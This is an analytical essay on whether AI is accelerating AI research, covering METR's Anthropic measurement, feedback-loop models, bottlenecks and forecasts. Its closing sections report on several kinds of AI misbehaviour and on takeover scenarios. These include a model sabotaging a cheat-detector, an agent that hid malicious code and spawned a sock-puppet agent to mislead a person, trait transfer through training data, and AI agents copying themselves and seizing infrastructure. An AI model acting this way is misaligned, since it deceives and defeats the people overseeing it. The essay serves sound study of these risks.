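Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up research without this skill. Major new ideas are years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI does nearly all of this, each person can direct far more work. I think this argument is largely right for the next model or two. But when agents run experiments with little human time, the experiments still use scarce computing power, so a badly chosen question wastes more of it than before.

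### From code to progress

Even if AI wrote all the code, research would not necessarily go faster. If AI writes four lines for every line a person writes, its share is 80 per cent. The total amount of code may have grown fivefold, if people write as much as before, or not at all, if AI has replaced four fifths of what they used to write.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company's tracking attributed four-fifths of that code to Claude. The remaining fifth is about 1.6 times an engineer's whole daily output in 2024, but people are probably not writing more code by hand than they did then. That fifth also includes files that other programs generate and some of Claude's code that the tracking missed.

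More code does not mean proportionally more research. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

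One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of work on its most important problems.

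People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, yet afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20 per cent.

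That trial is now out of date as a measure of AI, but its warning about surveys still holds. METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on the new data in February (METR, 2026). With AI, programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time and new recruits about 4 per cent less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the real gain was bigger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the trial that they no longer wanted to do without AI. This makes the old design hard to repeat, since programmers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most.

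METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to estimate researchers' speed from the amount of code. He assumed that new code is as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, an eightfold increase in code implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

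A simple formula of this kind shows how the numbers fit together:

research output = (code)^a × (other research work)^(1−a)

If coding has weight a in research, an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by 8^a, provided other work stays the same. But progress in AI also depends on computing power for experiments, and researchers don't get more chips by working faster. If research output and computing power have equal weight and computing power stays the same, progress is multiplied by the square root of 8^a.

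| Weight of coding | Gain in research output | Gain in progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1/3 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1/2 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 2/3 | 4 times | 2 times |

The bottom row agrees with the Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output, but the support is weak because both weights are guesses. Also, if AI writes longer code than people do for the same job, the amount of coding work done rose less than eightfold. The table does show how one person can truthfully report eight times the code while another sees progress less than twice as fast.

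### Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public attempt to measure overall progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

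They needed a measure of ability that stays useful as models master one test after another. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. The basic idea is that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability A and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

The number s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73 per cent. A model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and one more unit raises its score to 95 per cent. The index treats the two improvements as equal, although the first adds 23 percentage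 points to the raw score and the second adds only 7.

METR then compared how many units Anthropic's models gained per year before and after October 2025. The rate since then has been 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

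This went against what some careful observers had expected. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Part of the explanation is that outsiders see only released models. Mowshowitz says the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because more of Anthropic's internal models were added.

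The result depends a good deal on the method. With other reasonable choices METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the recent change look too big, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, on which AI improves fastest, so progress on choosing questions or judging results could be much slower without affecting it.

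Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it said much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier case in which the public and private accounts differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report.

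A faster pace could also have causes other than AI, such as more chips or staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this most simply means that Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

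## Whether each generation would speed up the next

If AI is the main reason Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, then AI systems are already helping people build better ones. But the compounding premise requires each improvement to make the next one larger or quicker, so a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would not satisfy it.

Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but he didn't show that each generation would speed up the next. If each machine works 10 per cent faster than its maker, but each new design takes 20 per cent more work than the last, then design slows down even though the machines keep getting better. If the first design takes a year, the tenth takes about two years and two months. With the two percentages swapped, design speeds up, and the tenth takes five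 and a half months.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In most fields, later improvements take more work. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several industries with the number of people doing the research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The output of each researcher also fell in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

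Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A machine that does research could do this extra work itself, provided it improves fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. So falling research productivity is a reason to doubt that each generation would speed up the next, but it does not refute the idea.

The philosopher David Thorstad built on these findings in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), where he argues against the idea that AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders should provide strong evidence. He argues that growth usually slows because good ideas run out, because one step that can't be sped up delays the rest, or because physical resources run short. He adds that more computing power often brings disappointing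 gains. Exponential growth in hardware has brought only roughly linear improvement in chess programs and weather forecasts.

Thorstad also examined the arguments of the best-known defenders, including Bostrom, who described the process with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad objected that Bostrom described ways recalcitrance might be low without showing that it would stay low.

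The chess example is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. On the usual rating scale, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as it also does with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A more useful measure is how much more research gets done when AI ability rises by one unit, whatever the unit is.

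Thorstad makes a stronger case when he doubts that acceleration would last. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite him in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, when they call sustained acceleration a strong assumption. They expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows at what point the frictions would begin. But growth can still be very fast in the middle of such a curve. The 2000 argument depends on a series of better machines rather than endless growth, and a few years of fast growth might be enough to produce several.

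### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress in AI that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, reaching a given level of ability takes half as much training computation. The training computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about two and a half each year.

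Past progress affects further progress directly, because researchers have better methods to build on but have already used up the easier ideas. It also has an indirect effect, because more efficient training produces a more capable AI system, which then helps with the research.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Let p be the direct effect of A on new progress, q the effect of AI ability on new progress, and r the effect of A on AI ability. If A rises by 1 per cent, AI ability rises by r per cent, which adds q × r per cent to new progress. The total effect is

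E = p + q × r

New progress here means the amount added to A each year, and the growth rate is that amount divided by A. For the growth rate to go up when A rises by 1 per cent, the amount added must rise by more than 1 per cent. So the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is E > 1. If E is constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1).

Suppose p is 0.4, q is 0.5 and r is 0.8. Then E = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate has changed by a factor of 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, so progress is fading. Now let AI be more useful in research, with q at 0.9. Then E = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and a tenfold gain multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.12, or 1.32. If efficiency is tripling each year at the start, and the company adds no staff or chips, the next three tenfold gains take this long:

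| Tenfold gain | E = 0.8 | E = 1.12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| Second | 4.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Third | 6.7 years | 1.1 years |

In the right-hand column, the times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and efficiency would become infinite after about 7.6 years. Since that can't happen, at least one of the elasticities must fall before then. Kurzweil's model of computing, in which new knowledge is proportional to existing knowledge, has an E of exactly 1 when spending is constant. This is the boundary between the two cases, where growth is exponential at a constant percentage rate.

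Chip density rose about two-million-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. If new progress is proportional to the number of researchers, p must be about 0.8, because two million to the power of 0.2 is roughly 18. That alone is too low for each generation to speed up the next, which requires a total above 1. A feedback loop through AI that added more than 0.2 would be enough, even in a field where ideas keep getting harder to find.

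### Fifteen per cent

Nobody has measured p, q and r separately for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearranged the condition into quantities that they could estimate, at least roughly:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of ability × ability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and the chips used for experiments, so the return is about 1.

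Ability was measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's relation to training computation implies that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 of a unit, so a whole unit takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. With a return of 1, meaning that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If a model that is one unit better supplies that 15 per cent by itself, the loop can continue without outside help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to continue, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

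They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per unit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 units works out to about 9 per cent per unit, because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. This estimate is probably too high, because it relies on a staff survey and because labour is only part of what research needs.

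The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Some researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. The return to research would then be 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency does not grow to match the effort, the return falls and the threshold rises.

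Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was probably still too weak but getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a two-year average probably understates how much the newest unit of ability helps them.

### What the newer figures imply

METR's report on Anthropic appeared seven weeks later. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the doubled pace to estimate how much researchers' work had sped up. A model's ability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, though Cotra allowed for a range of 2 to 3. If labour and computing power again have equal weight in research, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.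 Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her final guess was about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

That is much more than the fourfold gain in the calibration, but ability also rose quickly. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's version of the index had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. Suppose that AI gave no speed-up in October 2025 and a twelvefold one a year later. Spread over 29 points, that is again a gain of 9 per cent per point. If labour has only half the weight in research, total effort grows by about 4 per cent per point. This estimate is rough because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal one on Epoch's, but it does not take the loop past 15 per cent.

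The average could still hide a recent rise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that each extra point must have been adding a larger speed-up than the one before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each link in the loop. He now thinks a given rise in ability produces much more research labour than he had expected, and a given amount of research effort produces somewhat more progress. The second change would lower the 15 per cent threshold. He is less sure how much extra labour helps when computing power is limited, and thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

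Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because the company has also been adding staff and chips. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes whether a loop sustains itself with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is the research productivity that an improvement adds, divided by the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if it is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In his basic model, hiring more people speeds up progress without changing this number, so fast progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A loop that has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

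Burtsev also shows that companies can pass the threshold together when none passes it alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies has a feedback strength of 0.7 at that company and 0.4 at its rival, which benefits through published papers, hired staff or shared tools. The combined strength is 1.1, above the threshold of 1, so gains grow across the pair. Measuring feedback only at Anthropic would not detect this.

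### The work that does not speed up

A common reason for a loop to weaken is that AI speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for machines with many processors, gives the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 90 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes 9.2 times faster. Making AI infinitely fast raises this only to 10, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old speed. Automating half of that tenth as well would double the limit to 20.

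Real research is more flexible than this, since people can move their time to whatever is slowing them down. Kwa considered the strict case, in which a unit of code is useful only with a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code, so either the other work is not such a strict limit, or much of the new code is for tasks that people would previously have skipped.

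Computing power for experiments is a harder limit, because an AI researcher cannot produce more of it by working faster. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If labour and computing power substitute for each other fairly well, as in Cotra's calculation, a hundredfold increase in labour still makes research ten times faster. If they substitute poorly, it might not even double the pace, because researchers would not have enough computing power to test all their ideas.

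Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether labour can replace computing power in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how each company's mix of labour and computing power changed with their relative prices. In their basic analysis, the companies could easily replace one with the other. A second analysis assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that analysis the two were complements, so extra labour without more chips would achieve little. The data were not enough to show whether that assumption was right.

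The doubled pace at Anthropic is some evidence against the worst case. Davidson infers that extra labour helps even without a matching increase in chips, but he thinks computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several bottlenecks from the public version.

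Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that efficiency had improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

ability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computation and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies ability by ten, but raising it further does nothing until someone buys more chips. The real limit is probably softer. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because large runs were what their companies kept buying, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for different ones.

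The supply of chips can't keep growing at its present rate without an enormous amount of money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency triples, which together multiply effective computing power about 11-fold. If spending stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 7.5-fold a year to make up the difference. AI could help pay for more chips, since better models bring in more revenue. That loop is slow because it depends on factories and power stations, and local opposition can delay it further. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data centre projects ended after opposition from people living nearby.

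### Spurts and narrow gains

A loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 per cent, and making it a hundred times more efficient cuts the total by only another 4.5 percentage points. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

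In one version of Burtsev's model, each method of building AI has a limit, and improvements get harder as researchers approach it. If the strength of feedback stays the same, his reproduction number shrinks in proportion to the distance left. If that number starts at 2, it drops to 1 halfway to the limit, and gains die away after that. A new method can move the limit, much as Kurzweil expected a new kind of hardware to take over whenever the old one levelled off. To restart the loop, AI would need to invent such methods, which the models in Epoch AI's test mostly failed to do.

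Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that the rest of the economy needs, and only the first group appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training efficient, and at other tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as mathematics and programming, while its judgement on harder questions improved slowly. The recent rise in Anthropic's index, which mostly covers tasks that can be checked this way, is consistent with either a narrow or a broad acceleration.

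Narrow progress could become broad if a system found, for instance, a method that helps models learn from much less data. It could also stall if better algorithms eventually depend on choosing the right questions, because a system that improves only on checkable tasks would run out of improvements it can find.

### Experiments in the physical world

Drexler did not expect experiments to slow a fast machine by much, because it would have assemblers to build its equipment and moving parts work very quickly at the molecular scale. The argument is reasonable for testing molecular devices, but without assemblers the machine would have to use ordinary laboratories.

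Automated laboratories give some idea of how fast physical experiments can go. In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. It moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, and a program used the earlier results to choose each new round of experiments. The robot found a mixture that was about six times as good as the starting one at using light to make hydrogen from water. People would have needed months to do this work, but the robot still averaged only one experiment every 17 minutes.

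The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had the harder task of making inorganic powders that researchers had predicted by computer. In 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that in many cases it had made a known compound and the software had analysed the measurements incorrectly. Because the checking failed, a faster laboratory with the same fault would only have produced wrong results sooner.

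More recent systems let a language model design the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used Ginkgo's automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells. The cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent. Running many experiments side by side helps only if each one can start without the result of the last.

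At Drexler's speed of an engineer's year every ten seconds, a machine could do 2,880 engineer-years of thinking while it waited eight hours for a furnace. It could use some of that time to plan better experiments or replace them with simulations. AlphaFold, for example, can often predict a protein's structure without a laboratory, though it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. By Amdahl's law, if an engineer spends only 1 per cent of the year waiting for unavoidable physical tests, even infinitely fast thinking would speed up the work at most a hundredfold. Drexler was therefore right that physical experiments would allow a large speed-up, but without assemblers it would be far less than a millionfold.

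A machine that improves AI software does not need furnaces, because its experiments are computer programs. But a large training run can last months, and a faster researcher does not make the chips run faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count training time among the main possible obstacles. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.5 and each generation takes six months to arrive, the effect of an improvement cannot double in less than about ten months, however fast the research goes. Companies could shorten this by updating existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, but each update would still need computing and testing.

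### Forecasts

The earliest dates in well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the group expected less of a speed-up before full automation. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the date more than a year closer, to mid-2028, as programming agents improved faster than the group had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small change.

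METR's report changed their minds in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been at the historical rate, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than give it up. They used several methods:

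| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

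The dates agree well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them use recent data from Anthropic. Two years of steady growth could also end for any of the reasons above. Most of the simple methods leave out the feedback from automation, so their dates are too late if that feedback is strong. The dates could still be right if it is weak, because an AI system can take over human research work even if progress does not then speed up indefinitely. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without people.

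Panels outside the companies have been much more cautious. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

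Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That milestone is if anything harder than the panel's, so a difference in milestones can't by itself explain the gap of about twenty years between the two groups' forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, before METR measured Anthropic's pace, so some members would probably choose earlier dates now. Most of the gap must still come from different views about how far success on checkable research tasks carries over to everything else. Requiring AI to succeed in every occupation also makes a forecast later, because the date then depends on the slowest occupation.

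Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between these camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can use a better model for diagnosis. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's harms, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

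Slow adoption would not directly stop an AI company from using AI in its own research. The company can automate its experiments without a hospital's permission, and it can change its own procedures in weeks. But it needs customers and investors to pay for the next round of chips. If computing power turns out to be the main bottleneck, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would also slow the research.

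## What would make such a machine a catastrophe

A machine could satisfy all five premises and do no harm. It might think far faster than people and design a better successor every year, while working only on the problems its owners chose and stopping when told. Kurzweil accepted all five premises and looked forward to the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* criticises arguments that jump from advanced intelligence to human extinction without separate evidence for each intermediate step, such as the machine's access to the outside world and the failure of safeguards.

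A self-designing machine becomes a catastrophe if its aims are wrong or go wrong as it redesigns itself, it improves faster than people can notice and correct the fault, and it can act on the physical world at scale. People could also cause a disaster with a machine that obeys them perfectly, but that danger does not depend on self-design.

### Whether aims survive redesign

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His best-known paper, published in 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Gizmodo notes that writers who quote the paper usually omit that claim and his proviso that the machine be "docile" enough to tell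 people how to control it.

The proviso is harder to meet than it sounds, because the machine has to be obedient and also know a method of control that will work on its successors. People would also be taking this advice from a machine whose obedience is in doubt.

There is some reason to expect a machine to pass its goal on to its successor, since a successor with a different goal might work against the original one. But this would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and the machine might lack a way to do it. Engineers give today's models their goals through training, and nobody can reliably read those goals from the weights.

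Experiments show that one model can pass traits to another without anyone noticing. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They repeated the experiment with a model that earlier training had made malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of harmless questions. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights. AI companies often train new models on the output of older ones, so bad aims could get past a filter that checks only the meaning of the text, and good aims might spread in the same way.

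A model with bad aims could also weaken the checks on its successor. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that had read about ways to cheat on programming tasks and learned to use them in training. When researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. By contrast, the agents in AIDE² did not become more dishonest from version to version, though only their harness changed.

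A machine that designs its successors has many chances to introduce small faults. If each redesign has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling the machine's aims, and nobody repairs the damage, the chance of spoiled aims rises to about 18 per cent after ten generations and 50 per cent after 35. Regular repairs would keep the risk much lower, provided people can still correct the machine.

### Christiano's warning

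Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In the takeover he described, AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

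In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the coming year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence arriving within the year would lead to a takeover in that same year.

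Christiano expects AI to become much better than people at almost everything during a period of rapid self-improvement, and he expects people to lose control of it along the way. Training rewards a model for getting high marks, not for wanting to help. Better marking should limit this problem for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest as they improve, which is very close to Good's proviso.

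*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example that Christiano used. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When a person stood in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the person that the code was reasonable. This shows that a model can treat human oversight as an obstacle, but it is not evidence of a lasting aim to gain power, because the agent was pursuing the task it had been given.

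At the same event, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison is a little too pessimistic, since people can use a proof checker to confirm a theorem that none of them could have proved. But they have no such tool for judging whether a successor's aims are good.

Whether the machine improves faster than people can correct it also depends on the compounding premise. Suppose each generation takes six months to design and people need two months to test it. If the pace stays the same, people can always finish testing one generation before the next is ready. If each generation takes 30 per cent less time than the last, work on the fifth starts after about 15 months and takes only about six weeks, so the machine can finish it before people have tested the fourth. People could still make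 the machine wait, but only if they were willing to lose time to their rivals.

Christiano's main worry about waiting is that if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which could take six to twelve months.

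He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. His evidence includes hundreds of recent mathematical results from AI and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled. These findings make rapid progress more plausible but don't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. His argument for better security is stronger than his predicted dates, because theft would make it harder to slow down no matter when superintelligence arrives.

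### Reaching the physical world

In the original picture, the machine could act without human help. Drexler called an automated engineer combined with assemblers a "genie machine" because it would make whatever people asked for. Joining the technologies adds most to the danger by removing the need for human help. Without assemblers, a design has to pass through factories, suppliers and workers, who take months and can refuse.

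Nobody has built a genie machine, so an AI system today has to act through computer networks and people. Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarizes Christiano's scenario, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

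Running a billion copies would take about 60 one-gigawatt data centres, assuming three GB200 accelerators could run a hundred copies at once. Three are needed to hold a model with a trillion 4-bit weights, which takes up 500 gigabytes of memory. A few million copies might be enough to do great damage, but they would still depend on people to run the power stations and replace broken chips.

The machine could get people to do this work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. People might also hand over control of their own accord. Joy was disturbed by a passage in which Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually society would be too complicated to run without the machines, and switching them off "would amount to suicide". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats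 a permanent loss of human influence as a separate outcome from extinction, one that can happen gradually and without a disaster.

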